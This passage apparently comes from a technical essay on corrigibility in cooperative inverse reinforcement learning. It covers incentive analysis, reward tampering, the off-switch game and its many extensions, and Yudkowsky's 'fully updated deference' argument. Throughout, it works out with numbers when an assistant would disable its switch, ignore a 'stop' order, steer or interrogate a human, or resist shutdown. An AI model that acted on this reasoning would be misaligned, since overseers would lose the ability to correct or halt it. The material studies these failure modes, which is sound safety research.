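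The proofs cover diagrams with one decision. This is enough for choosing a whole policy at once, and fixing the policies for later decisions reduces a problem with several decisions to this form. Everitt, Carey and colleagues' *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams* lists the extension to several decisions and several agents as future work. The tests are therefore a guide to a CIRL game in which both players adapt to each other, but they haven't been proven for it. This matters less for Θ than for the other nodes, because neither player's actions can affect Θ, however many decisions there are.

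### Applying the tests to Θ and to the human's actions

To analyze a single decision, we can treat the human's policy as a set of fixed probabilities, fix the agent's policies for its other actions, and look only at its second action, A_2. By then the agent has seen the human's first action, A_1^H, and it can still affect her third, A_3^H, by changing the state she will be in. "Yes" in the table means that the graph admits the incentive.

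| | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Θ | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A_1^H, already seen | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A_3^H, still to come | Not defined | No | Yes | Yes |

Θ has value of information because it has a direct arrow to every reward, and nothing the agent observes can block a direct arrow. The response incentive on Θ comes from the path through the human's behaviour, Θ → A_1^H → A_2. If she had wanted something else, she would probably have acted differently, and so would the agent.

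In the project example, suppose the assistant cannot hand the decision to the owner and thinks the project is good with probability p = 0.8. Carrying it out is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. If the assistant knew whether the project was good, it would carry out only good ones, worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average, so the value of information is 4. This value peaks at 6.67 when p = 2/3, where the assistant is indifferent between going ahead and switching itself off, and falls to 0.2 at p = 0.99. An agent therefore has a strong incentive to learn about Θ only while it is unsure in a way that affects its choice.

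The value of control is 10 − 4 = 6, because an assistant that could set Θ would make the owner someone who wants the project. This value doesn't predict anything the assistant will do, because the assistant can't set Θ. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) cites an older definition of value of control as the most a decision-maker should pay "a hypothetical wizard" to control an uncertain variable. In the same paper, an agent has an incentive to control a variable only if it can influence that variable within the model, since incentives are supposed to predict behaviour.

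So the agent would gain from changing Θ, and the only obstacle is that no path leads from its actions to Θ. If the agent can change a real person's preferences, the correct diagram has an arrow from an action to Θ, and the graph then admits a control incentive on Θ.

The human's future action does lie on such a path, A_2 → S_3 → A_3^H → S_4 → R_4, so the graph admits an incentive for the agent to influence what she does next. Whether that is a problem depends on why the agent would want to influence her.

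### When the agent only wants better data

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, give conditions under which the agent has only one such reason. They study what they call direct learning, in which rewards depend on the user's true preferences and the agent learns about those preferences from data D_t that the user provides. They count CIRL as an example. The data might be answers, ratings, demonstrations or ordinary behaviour. They make three assumptions:

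- Assumption 1′: the data are private to the agent, so no arrow runs from D_t to any state.
- Assumption 2′: the data carry no information about how the state changes, so no arrow runs from Θ to any state.
- Assumption 3′: rewards do not depend on the data, so no arrow runs from D_t to any reward.

Under Assumptions 1′ and 3′, the data can affect rewards only through the agent's own later actions. The agent chooses how to respond to the data, so it gains nothing by biasing them towards a particular answer. It could gain only by making them more informative, and under Assumption 2′ they are informative only about Θ. Therefore, the only instrumental goal that a direct learning agent may have for the data is to make them more informative of the intended reward function (Claim 4 of the paper).

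Bayes' rule shows why the assistant gains nothing by pushing the owner toward a particular answer. Suppose it thinks the project is good with probability 0.8 and asks the owner, who gives the wrong answer one time in ten. She says "go" with probability 0.74, which raises the assistant's probability to 0.973, and "stop" with probability 0.26, which lowers it to 0.308. The average is 0.74 × 0.973 + 0.26 × 0.308 = 0.8, the same as before she answered. No question can make the assistant expect to become more confident that the project is good. If it tricked her into saying "go", it would know about the trick and learn nothing from her answer, provided its model of her accounts for tricks.

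Everitt and colleagues compare several agents in a small grid world where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants only diamonds, but the initial reward function rewards rocks instead. Two tiles hold the reward function's settings. Stepping on either tile flips its setting, and visiting the user corrects both.

A standard reinforcement learning agent changes the settings so that rocks and diamonds both give reward, and collects both. An agent that judges the future by its present reward function avoids the user and collects rocks if it foresees that a correction would change its later behaviour. A direct learning agent that knows the user is trustworthy goes to her as soon as possible and then collects diamonds. If the grid also contained an untrustworthy source, the direct learning agent would not update on information from that source.

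The direct learning agent therefore seeks correction rather than merely not resisting it. Everitt and colleagues note in their progress report that agents that optimise their current reward function lack an incentive to learn. A CIRL agent has that incentive, but it must infer a variable it never observes.

Wanting information can be harmful. Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent might forcefully interrogate the user to learn more about her preferences. Claim 4 doesn't rule this out, because an interrogation can make the data more informative. They also cite work by Armstrong and others on "uninfluenceable" learning, in which an agent cannot intentionally influence which reward function it infers. Such an agent may still speed up its learning by undesirable means.

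CIRL partly addresses this worry, because the human's dislike of interrogation is one of her preferences and so belongs in the shared reward. With p at 0.8, learning whether the project is good is worth at most 4, so an assistant that correctly counts an interrogation as a loss of 50 would not start one. But if the designers left this loss out of the reward function, the assistant would interrogate her to gain 0.2. The assistant also has to weigh the loss before it knows her preferences well, which is when information is worth most, and it may be wrong about how people answer under pressure. I don't think this reply removes the worry, since it works only as well as the assistant's initial model of what people mind.

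### When her actions also change the world

CIRL breaks Assumption 1′ because Everitt and colleagues' 2019 diagram has an arrow from each human action to the next state. CIRL's formal definition also breaks Assumption 3′, since the reward function takes the human's action as an argument. For example, when the human makes two staples to show the agent what she likes, she also ends up owning two more staples.

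The agent then has a second reason to influence her, which can work against the first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cook reaches for either tomatoes or bread. She wants soup with probability 0.9 and a sandwich otherwise. She is in a hurry and takes the wrong ingredient one time in five. The dish she wants is worth 1 and the other 0.

If her choice is only a signal and the robot does the cooking, Assumption 1′ holds. The robot should make soup whichever ingredient she takes, because even after seeing her take bread, it assigns a 69% probability that she wants soup. It earns 0.9 on average, and hiding the bread would gain it nothing. If her choice instead determines which dish gets made, letting her choose freely earns 0.8, because she errs a fifth of the time. Hiding the bread earns 0.9, so the robot hides it, and her action then carries no information about what she wants.

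This robot has the right prior and the right human model, and it maximises her reward. Claim 4 would have ruled out its behaviour. It steers her because her chance of error (0.2) is larger than its doubt about what she wants (0.1), and it would leave the bread where it was if she were more careful. Steering can also be welcome, as when a robot clears a path for someone carrying a hot pan, and the graph is the same in all these cases.

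The human's behaviour also helps the agent coordinate with her. Her later actions depend on Θ and change the state, so an agent that learns about Θ can better predict what she will do and choose actions that complement hers.

Because the agent shares the human's reward, it has no reason to compete with her for the work. Laidlaw and colleagues tried a variant in Minecraft in which the assistant earned reward only for its own building. They warn that this variant no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might keep the human from acting so that it could take those actions itself.

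### Why the human teaches

The human's first action also has a path to reward through the agent's action, A_1^H → A_2 → S_3 → R_3, so the graph admits an incentive for her to influence what the agent does. She can do so by choosing actions it will learn from. In CIRL, she teaches only when doing so increases the reward they share. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this with research on optimal teaching, where efficient learning is itself the objective.

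The paperclips and staples example shows how much teaching helps. When the human teaches, she makes one of each for any θ between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.446 and 0.554), rather than only at θ = 1/2.

This is an equilibrium because each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's. An agent that expects her to act as if alone infers from two staples that θ is below 1/2, with a mean of 1/4, so it values 90 staples at 67.5 and the mixed batch at 50. It therefore responds to staples with staples, to paperclips with paperclips and to a mixed pair with a mixed batch. Her best reply to this agent is to use the cut-offs 41/92 and 51/92. An agent that knows she uses these cut-offs still does best by responding in the same way.

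If θ is 0.45 and she makes a mixed pair, the agent that expects her to act as if alone becomes certain, wrongly, that θ is 1/2. It still makes the mixed batch, so her teaching has got her what she wanted. A correct belief about θ is useful to her only as far as it helps the agent take the right action.

With every θ equally likely, the expected total over both rounds works out as follows.

| | Expected total reward |
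|---|---|
| Agent ignores what she makes | 51.50 |
| She acts as if alone, agent learns from it | 69.00 |
| She teaches, agent learns from it | 69.27 |
| Agent knows θ from the start | 69.28 |

Nearly all the gain comes from the agent's learning. Teaching adds only 0.27 on average because it changes the human's action in just 11% of cases, though it adds more in those cases (about 4 at θ = 0.49). The two players come so close to the full-knowledge result because the agent has only three options and the human has three possible signals. After she makes two staples, θ could still be anything up to 0.446, but learning its exact value would gain the agent almost nothing.

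Teaching matters more when the agent has more to learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot on a grid. The reward of each square is a weighted sum of either 3 or 10 features, which measure how close the square is to certain points, and θ is the list of weights. For the first half of the game, the robot watches as the human steers it. It infers θ with maximum-entropy IRL, a standard method that assumes the human's behaviour is noisily optimal. The robot then starts from a random square and acts alone.

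An algorithm played the human in two ways. As an expert, it simply collected as much reward as it could. As a teacher, it chose the path τ that maximised

φ(τ)ᵀθ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖².

The first term is the reward collected along the path. In the second, φ(τ) counts the features the path passes through, and φ_θ is the count the robot would expect from someone with preferences θ. The weight η sets how much reward the teacher will give up to convey θ to the robot. In the paper's example, the expert goes straight to the best spot and stays there, so the robot learns where that spot is and little else. The teacher visits both areas of high reward, so the robot gets a much better estimate of the reward across the whole map.

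They ran both versions on 500 random values of θ for each number of features. The main measure was regret, the reward the robot loses by acting on its estimate instead of the true θ. The teacher did better on regret and on two measures of the error in the robot's estimate (F > 962 and p < 0.0001 throughout). These differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but the players were simulated, so the experiment didn't test whether people teach this way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues predict that experienced users will, and advise designers to expect demonstrations meant to help the robot learn quickly.

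A follow-up experiment varied how close to optimal the robot expected the human to be. Regret was lowest between the extremes. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from the human. If it expects perfect behaviour, many values of θ predict the same path, so the human has no way to show the robot which of them is correct.

### Learning in a trained assistant

This analysis assumes optimal players. A trained assistant may never learn the behaviour its incentives favour, and the Minecraft experiments of Laidlaw and colleagues show how that can happen. The assistant sees the human's actions but not the plan of the house. Both players receive +1 for each block placed or removed correctly and −1 for each mistake.

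They first trained assistants with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The version with a memory built none of the house. Early in training, an assistant that doesn't know the plan mostly makes mistakes, so it mainly learns from its rewards to stop building. It never discovers that it could watch the human, work out the plan and then help. The reward is also noisy, because it depends on the human's actions as well as the assistant's.

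The paper's own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates working out the plan from acting on it. It extends AlphaZero, which mastered chess and Go by combining a search through possible moves with a neural network that suggests moves and estimates how good a position is. AssistanceZero's network also predicts which block belongs at each location and what the human will do next, and the search uses these predictions to simulate the consequences of each action. The predicted plan serves as the agent's belief about Θ.

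The table shows the results on houses the assistants had not seen in training. Laidlaw and colleagues used two simulated humans, one that imitates recorded players and one that combines imitation with planning.

| Assistant | Simulated human | Share of house built by assistant | Human's building actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Imitation | – | 200 |
| PPO with memory | Imitation | 0% | 203 |
| Best PPO variant | Imitation | 7.2% | 191 |
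| AssistanceZero | Imitation | 27.0% | 158 |
| None | Imitation and planning | – | 245 |
| Pretrained to predict the human | Imitation and planning | 2.3% | 240 |
| Fine-tuned on an expert assistant | Imitation and planning | 2.9% | 241 |
| AssistanceZero | Imitation and planning | 26.0% | 179 |

Switching off the search after training did not hurt AssistanceZero's performance, so its advantage over PPO doesn't come from extra computation when it acts. Removing the network's memory cut the assistant's share of the house from 25.2% to about zero, because the assistant can't learn the human's plan without a record of what she has done.

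The pretrained and fine-tuned assistants are fairly weak stand-ins for the usual way of training coding assistants and chatbots. The recordings of an expert assistant came from only nine games, and Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare against full reinforcement learning from human feedback, which they say is hard to apply in this game. During training, AssistanceZero could also check its predicted plan against the true one, an advantage that no one has with real preferences.

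The assistants' performance also depended on which simulated human they were trained with. Models based on near-optimal play predicted real players' actions badly and built much faster than people do, and the assistants trained with them did worst. The assistants trained with models that combined imitation and planning did best.

Sixteen people then each built a house alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper, in varying order. On average, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for the human. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how it handled corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the player broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest. Nobody had programmed this response.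 A broken block is evidence that the player's plan has lower walls, which means the other extra blocks should go too.

Laidlaw and colleagues also sketch how to train a language model this way. The actions would be messages, θ would be a written task description, and a second model would play the user. The assistant would have an incentive to ask clarifying questions because it would be scored on the whole conversation rather than a single reply. A third model would judge from the task description whether the assistant had succeeded. The researchers expect less deception than with human raters, because fooling the user would not fool the judge. But the judge's verdict would be the reward, so an assistant that learned to mislead the judge would be rewarded for doing so.

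## The incentive to defer: the off-switch game

An agent can have an incentive to learn from a person and still have an incentive to stop her from switching it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces CIRL to a single decision to find out when an agent would leave its off switch working. An agent with a fixed goal tends to have an incentive to resist shutdown, and the paper shows that uncertainty about the goal can remove that incentive.

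### The game and its diagram

A robot is considering an action that is worth U to the human. She knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options:

- act at once without giving her a say, for example by disabling the switch, which is worth U;
- switch itself off, which is worth 0;
- tell her its plan and wait. She then either lets it act (worth U) or switches it off (worth 0).

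The running example of the assistant and its owner is this game with two possible values of U, +10 and −20, so it has the same diagram. Θ determines U and has an arrow to the human's choice H. Θ, H and the robot's choice A each have an arrow to the reward R.

The robot's incentive to defer depends on the arrow from Θ to H. Without it, the owner would press the switch with the same probability whatever U was. If she let the robot act with probability q, deferring would be worth q × E[U], which is never more than the better of acting (E[U]) and switching off (0). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe this case as replacing her decision node with a chance node. But a chance node does not remove the incentive if its probabilities depend on Θ, as the owner's do in the running example.

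### The theorem

Suppose the human is rational, meaning that she lets the robot act exactly when U is at least 0. Deferring then yields U when U is positive and 0 otherwise, for an average of E[max(U, 0)]. Without her, the robot can get E[U] by acting or 0 by switching itself off. Deferring therefore gains

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

Δ is never negative, because max(U, 0) is always at least U and at least 0, so its average is at least E[U] and at least 0. If the robot gives nonzero probability to both positive and negative values of U, Δ is greater than 0. Acting at once would then risk losses that the human would have prevented, and switching off would give up gains that she would have allowed.

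We can also write Δ in a form that is easier to compute. Let G = E[max(U, 0)] be the expected gain from the good cases and L = E[max(−U, 0)] the expected loss from the bad ones. Since E[U] = G − L, Δ is the smaller of G and L.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells an example by Stuart Russell in which Rob, an AI assistant, may book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with all values equally likely. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, Alice approves with probability 0.6, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90 instead, Rob is 90% sure she wants the hotel. Rob should still ask, but asking is now worth 40.5, compared with 40 for booking at once.

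In the running example with an owner who never errs, G is 10p and L is 20(1 − p). At p = 0.8, deferring therefore gains 4, equal to the value of information from the previous section. The two are equal because the assistant learns from the owner's answer whether U is positive, which is all it needs to know. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their result exactly analogous to the theorem that free information never has negative expected value.

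### The premises

The theorem and its interpretation rest on several premises:

- The robot is trying to maximise the human's utility, and its prior is correct.
- The human knows U and acts on it.
- Asking her costs nothing, and the game lasts one round.
- She is the robot's only source of information about U.
- The robot maximises expected utility.

A wrong prior does little harm if the human never errs, because Δ is then at least 0 under any prior. In that case, a robot that is certain of U is indifferent between deferring and its best alternative. When the human can err, the prior determines whether the robot defers.

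*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that the theorem assumes an AI that already tries to optimise a human's utility, and that building such an AI is a difficult open problem. *The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that real agents will usually treat their goals as settled, in which case the theorem gives them no positive reason to defer. It also acknowledges rival views, including Paul Christiano's argument that training which rewards deference could make deference stable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves point out that their model is limited because the robot has only one source of information about U. If it had another, it might disable its switch, learn about U from that source, and only then decide whether to act.

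### How much error the agent tolerates

Now let the owner in the running example give the wrong instruction with probability ε. At p = 0.9, carrying out the project at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. If the assistant defers, good projects go ahead with probability 1 − ε and bad ones with probability ε, so deferring is worth

9(1 − ε) − 2ε = 9 − 11ε.

The assistant therefore defers as long as ε is at most 2/11, or about 18%. For a general p, deferring is at least as good as acting when

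10p(1 − ε) − 20(1 − p)ε ≥ 10p − 20(1 − p).

Solving for ε gives the threshold

ε* = 20(1 − p) / (20(1 − p) + 10p).

| p | Value of acting at once | Gain from deferring if ε = 0 | Largest ε at which it defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 6 | 46% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 4 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 2 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 0.999 | 9.97 | 0.02 | 0.2% |

The threshold falls towards 0 as p approaches 1, a problem the next section discusses. The formula holds only when p is above 2/3, where acting is better than switching off. Below 2/3, the assistant compares deferring with switching itself off, and the threshold is 10p / (10p + 20(1 − p)), or 1/3 at p = 1/2. If the owner's error rate is above this threshold, the assistant switches itself off, and she loses only its help.

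The payoffs matter as much as p does. Neth gives a version of the hotel example in which a booking is worth 45 if Alice wants it (probability 0.9) and −5 if she doesn't. The same formula then gives 0.5 / (0.5 + 40.5), so Rob stops asking once the chance of a misleading answer exceeds about 1.2%. Here a wrong booking does little harm compared with missing one Alice wants. Neth notes that an answer can mislead because Rob mishears it, or because Alice is lying, deceiving herself or answering strategically.

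### Mistaken vetoes and mistaken approvals

The owner in the running example errs equally often in both directions. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop this restriction. They represent an irrational human as a rational player who sometimes has the opposite utility function, and show that the robot's best choice depends on just five numbers. These are the probability that U is positive, the average of U when it is positive and when it is negative, and the probability that the human chooses correctly in each of those two cases. Acting at once beats deferring when

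The robot does better by acting directly than by deferring to the human when the expected gain lost to her vetoes of good actions exceeds the expected loss avoided by her vetoes of harmful ones:

P(U ≥ 0) × P(she vetoes | U ≥ 0) × average gain > P(U < 0) × P(she vetoes | U < 0) × average loss.

The left side is what her mistaken vetoes cost, and the right side is what her correct vetoes save. (The paper's printed condition contains a slip, and this is the form that its payoffs imply.)

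Suppose p = 0.9 and the owner never vetoes a good project but approves nine out of ten bad ones. Deferring to her is worth 9 − 0.9 × 2 = 7.2, which is more than the 7 from going ahead without asking. If she instead catches every bad project but also vetoes a quarter of the good ones, deferring is worth only 0.75 × 9 = 6.75, so the assistant goes ahead without asking. Only mistaken vetoes give it a reason to bypass her, so it may bypass a cautious owner even though it would defer to one who approves nearly everything.

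*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) uses a simpler version with only the probability that the human prefers the action and the probability that she is rational. If ε is the probability that she is irrational, this version has the same form as the running example.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Their human lets the robot act with probability

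π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)).

A larger β here means more errors, the reverse of the earlier convention for the Boltzmann model. With β = 5, the owner vetoes 12% of good projects and approves 2% of bad ones, and deferring to her at p = 0.9 is worth 7.9. With β = 10, the error rates are 27% and 12%, and deferring is worth 6.3. The assistant would defer at β = 5 and go ahead without her at β = 10.

If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, they show that

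Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C).

C is the event that the human overrules what the robot would have done on its own, and |μ| P(C) is the robot's expected loss if she overruled it at random. The other term is how much the robot gains because her choices depend on U. In that term, π′ is the slope of π, which is how quickly she becomes more willing to approve as U rises. For example, if μ is 1 and she never errs, the robot gains 0.08 by deferring when σ is 1 and 0.40 when σ is 2.

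The robot therefore defers more readily when it is less certain and the human is more reliable. We would not always want it to defer, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it is supposed to do, and showing the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

### Why designers cannot simply add uncertainty

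Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a variant of the game in which the robot receives a noisy estimate of U and the designer can make it treat this estimate as noisier than it is. The extra uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to defer but made it less useful than a robot whose uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian posterior. Usefulness fell further when the robot had more actions to choose from, because it was more likely to propose the wrong one.

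Too little uncertainty is also a problem. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the human is boundedly rational, the robot leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain about her utilities. The paper concludes that designers should avoid machine learning models that do not represent uncertainty. But uncertainty isn't sufficient, because the assistant is uncertain at p = 0.9 and still bypasses an owner who errs a fifth of the time.

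### A hand on the switch, or an order the agent hears

Discussions of the off-switch game often conflate two ways of modeling the human's control over the agent. In the first, she operates the switch herself. Once the agent has deferred, her choice determines what happens, so the diagram has an arrow from H to R. In the second, the agent receives an order and then chooses what to do. The diagram has an information link from H to A, but no arrow from H to R, because her order can affect the reward only through the agent's choice.

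When the human controls the switch directly, her errors lower the agent's expected utility, sometimes enough to make deferring worse than acting alone. An agent that only hears an order from her can't expect to do worse by listening if it reasons correctly, because it can still do what it would have done anyway, but it may ignore the order. The table compares the two cases at p = 0.9.

| ε | Value of handing over control | Value of hearing the order, then choosing | Chance the project is good after "stop" | Response to "stop" |
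|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8.45 | 8.45 | 32% | Obeys |
| 0.10 | 7.9 | 7.9 | 50% | Obeys |
| 0.20 | 6.8 | 7 | 69% | Goes ahead |
| 0.30 | 5.7 | 7 | 79% | Goes ahead |

The assistant stops handing over control at the same error rate at which it starts to ignore orders. That rate is ε = 2/11, where an assistant that hears "stop" is still 2/3 sure that the project is good, and going ahead has an expected value of 0. Above that rate, an assistant that can choose whether to hand over control goes ahead without asking, and an assistant that receives orders goes ahead even when told to stop. Neth notes that ignoring the order is no better than not asking.

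The original theorem does not distinguish the two diagrams, because an agent that believes the human never errs would obey her order anyway. Later papers often model only one of them. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, discussed below, the human's choice takes effect directly. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, the shutdown command is part of a message, and the robot then chooses what to do. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, compares a system that treats a shutdown order as evidence with one hard-coded to obey it, and finds the hard-coded system safer when the reward function is wrong.

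A working switch has an advantage that the table does not show. Suppose the assistant hands over control and then, before the owner answers, becomes wrongly convinced that the project is good. The owner can still stop the assistant if she controls the switch, but if it only hears her order, the assistant will go ahead anyway.

### When asking costs something

Asking for approval takes up the owner's time, and the assistant must wait for an answer. At p = 0.9, deferring to an owner who never errs gains 2, so the assistant stops asking if each question lowers the payoff by more than 2. At p = 0.99, it stops if each question lowers the payoff by more than 0.2.

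In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) study this cost along with human error and repeated play. They point out that it is sometimes better for a robot not to ask. A household robot that asked permission before picking up each mug would never do anything its owner had not approved, but it would be nearly useless.

Repeated play gives the robot a new reason to avoid shutdown. In one example, a game lasts 100 rounds and the robot has two actions, a (worth −1) and b (worth +1). The robot proposes a, and the human tells it to shut down. The robot learns that a is bad, but it could still do something useful in the remaining 99 rounds. It therefore disobeys her by doing nothing for the rest of the round and then proposing b. The problem goes away if she can also answer "wait". She would then say "wait" whenever another action might be worth taking and order a shutdown only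 when none was, so the robot would have no reason to disobey.

Human error gets worse over many rounds because people find long, conditional plans hard to judge. Freedman and Gleave suggest asking the human to approve only plans in which the robot checks with her before each small step. This makes her answers more reliable but brings back the burden of asking, since the robot must question her at every step.

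They conclude that the off-switch result depends heavily on its assumptions, but find the failures fairly mild. Their incorrigible robots mostly pause, look for more information or act cautiously, and are unlikely to carry out the plan the human has just rejected. This is less reassuring when the human errs often, because a robot that is confident enough will then carry out the rejected plan.

### When the agent knows something the human doesn't

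The original game assumes that the human knows everything relevant to U. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) give each player private information about the situation. They find that an assistant may avoid shutdown even if the human is perfectly rational, asking carries no penalty and both players want the same thing.

In the main example, a human wants to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0 with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant has code for the task. The code is equally likely to be legacy (made for 1.0) or modern (made for 2.0), and only the assistant knows which. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0.

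| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks. A human on version 1.0 expects an average of −1 and says no, and a human on version 2.0 expects +2 and says yes. The average over all four cases is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. But a human on version 1.0 rejects legacy code that would have worked, because she can't tell it from modern code that would crash her computer.

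The assistant does better if it runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The human then knows that any question is about modern code, so she says no on version 1.0 and yes on version 2.0. The average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 7/4. Garber and colleagues show that this is the only optimal pair of policies. The assistant acts without consulting her in half of all cases. In one of these, legacy code on version 2.0, she would have stopped it if she had known which code it was about to run.

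They also prove that the original result still holds when the assistant's observation gives no information about the state beyond what the human's observation gives. In that case, some optimal pair of policies has the assistant always defer. This condition holds if the human's observation d-separates the assistant's observation from the state. If instead the human's observation adds nothing to the assistant's, the assistant never needs to defer.

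Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the assistant ask less. Another version of the example has three equally likely operating systems and two equally likely types of code.

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant should always ask, for an average payoff of 1. If she can see the whole number, always asking averages 7/6, but running type A code without asking and asking only about type B averages 4/3. She can then infer from a question that the code is type B, and she knows enough about her system to use that information. Garber and colleagues also construct a game in which giving the assistant less information makes it defer less.

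Letting the players talk before they act never lowers the best payoff they can achieve, but it can reduce deference. If the assistant can report everything it has observed, there is an optimal solution in which it always defers. In the file deletion example, it could report the type of code and let the human decide, for an average payoff of 2. If the human can report everything she has observed, there is an optimal solution in which the assistant never defers. The effects are harder to predict when communication is limited. In some games, adding one message to the set the assistant can send moves it from always deferring to almost never deferring.

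Garber and colleagues also study a human who considers only her own observation and ignores the fact that the assistant has asked. Giving her more information can still make the assistant defer less, and it can now also lower the payoff.

One could object that the assistant avoids shutdown in these games only when this serves the human on average. Garber and colleagues answer that the payoff function may leave out part of what she wants, so maximising it may not always be good for her. They leave open how often situations like their examples arise in practice.

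Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, responds by giving the agent a separate utility for deference, which takes priority over its task reward. He proves that such an agent is corrigible in an adapted version of Garber and colleagues' game. Deference then no longer depends on the agent's uncertainty, but it can lower the payoff. In the file deletion example, the average payoff would fall from 7/4 to 1 if the assistant always had to ask and could not report the type of code.

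### Does the agent have to value information?

Neth questions a premise that most of these papers accept, that an agent will want free information. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent never expects to do worse by learning before it chooses, provided that it maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule. The agent can plan to ignore what it learns, which leaves its expected utility unchanged, and any other plan it prefers must be at least as good.

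An agent that is especially sensitive to bad outcomes can violate the first assumption. Neth cites Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, under which an agent may avoid information because it might be misleading. In one version, the agent starts from the worst outcome and multiplies each possible improvement by the square of the probability of getting at least that much. At p = 0.9, carrying out the project at once is then worth −20 + 0.9² × 30 = 4.3.

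Suppose the owner errs a quarter of the time and the assistant will hear her order before choosing. If she said "stop", its probability that the project is good would fall to 0.75. Going ahead would then be worth −20 + 0.75² × 30 = −3.1, so it would obey. If she said "go", it would go ahead. Before it hears her, however, this plan is worth only

−20 + 0.975² × 20 + 0.675² × 10 = 3.6.

Since 3.6 is less than 4.3, the risk-sensitive assistant prefers not to hear her and goes ahead at once. An assistant that maximised expected utility would listen to her, hear "stop", and go ahead anyway. But sensitivity to risk can also strengthen deference. When the owner operates the switch herself, the risk-sensitive assistant in this example defers up to an error rate of about 20%, compared with 18% for the assistant that maximises expected utility.

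Designers could respond by building only agents that maximise expected utility. Neth replies that many people are sensitive to risk and may want their assistants to share this attitude. Agents that use ranges of probabilities instead of exact ones can also turn down free information.

It is hard to justify any physical agent being certain that it will update correctly. Exact Bayesian updating is intractable in general, and even approximating it can be. A sophisticated agent would also know that its updating might go wrong. Neth argues that if an agent gives any positive probability to failing to update correctly, there is some decision in which it must reject free information to maximise expected utility. This does not show that such decisions are common, and Neth accepts that an agent might defer in almost all cases. But he worries that a single failure to defer could be irreversible, and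 that nobody has shown such failures to be rare.

Neth sees a dilemma for anyone who wants to prove that an AI will defer. Strong assumptions about the agent lead to interesting guarantees but may not hold for real systems, while weak assumptions apply to more systems but let us prove little.

He illustrates the stakes with Russell's example of a plan that stops climate change but permanently turns the sky orange. Rob is confident that people would accept this and suspects that their answer might mislead it, so it goes ahead without asking. But an agent that recognises how bad an irreversible mistake would be has much more reason to defer. With p = 0.999, a gain of 10 and a loss of 20, the assistant in the running example tolerates a human error rate of only 0.2%. If the loss is 1,000, it tolerates 9%.

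This protection depends on the agent estimating the loss and its probability roughly correctly. As Neth points out, the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from specifying human preferences correctly. If people's answers can mislead the agent, designers have to get its prior over those preferences right instead, which may be just as hard.

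## Does deference end once the agent has learned enough?

In the off-switch game, an agent defers because the human knows something it doesn't. A CIRL agent also has a reason to learn what the human knows, and as it becomes more certain, it takes less human error to make it stop deferring. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) raises this as an objection in Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, which describes research as of 2017. He argues that uncertainty about preferences won't keep a sufficiently capable agent deferring, and that such an agent may resist shutdown even before it has finished learning.

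### The argument

1. The agent doesn't know which of several candidate utility functions is the true one, but it believes that people's behaviour depends on which one is true.
2. It therefore has a reason to follow their instructions, including an instruction to shut down.
3. For the same reason, it can find out which candidate is true by watching them.
4. Once it has gathered all the evidence worth gathering, nothing people say will change what it does, so it has no further reason to defer.
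5. It can foresee this. If it expects to do better by learning first and then acting alone than by letting people take over, it has a reason to resist shutdown now.
6. The utility function it ends up with will probably be far from what people want, because nobody knows how to write down a prior and an update rule that reliably lead to the right one.

Steps 1 to 5 explain why the agent would resist shutdown, and step 6 explains why that would be dangerous.

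### Yudkowsky's example

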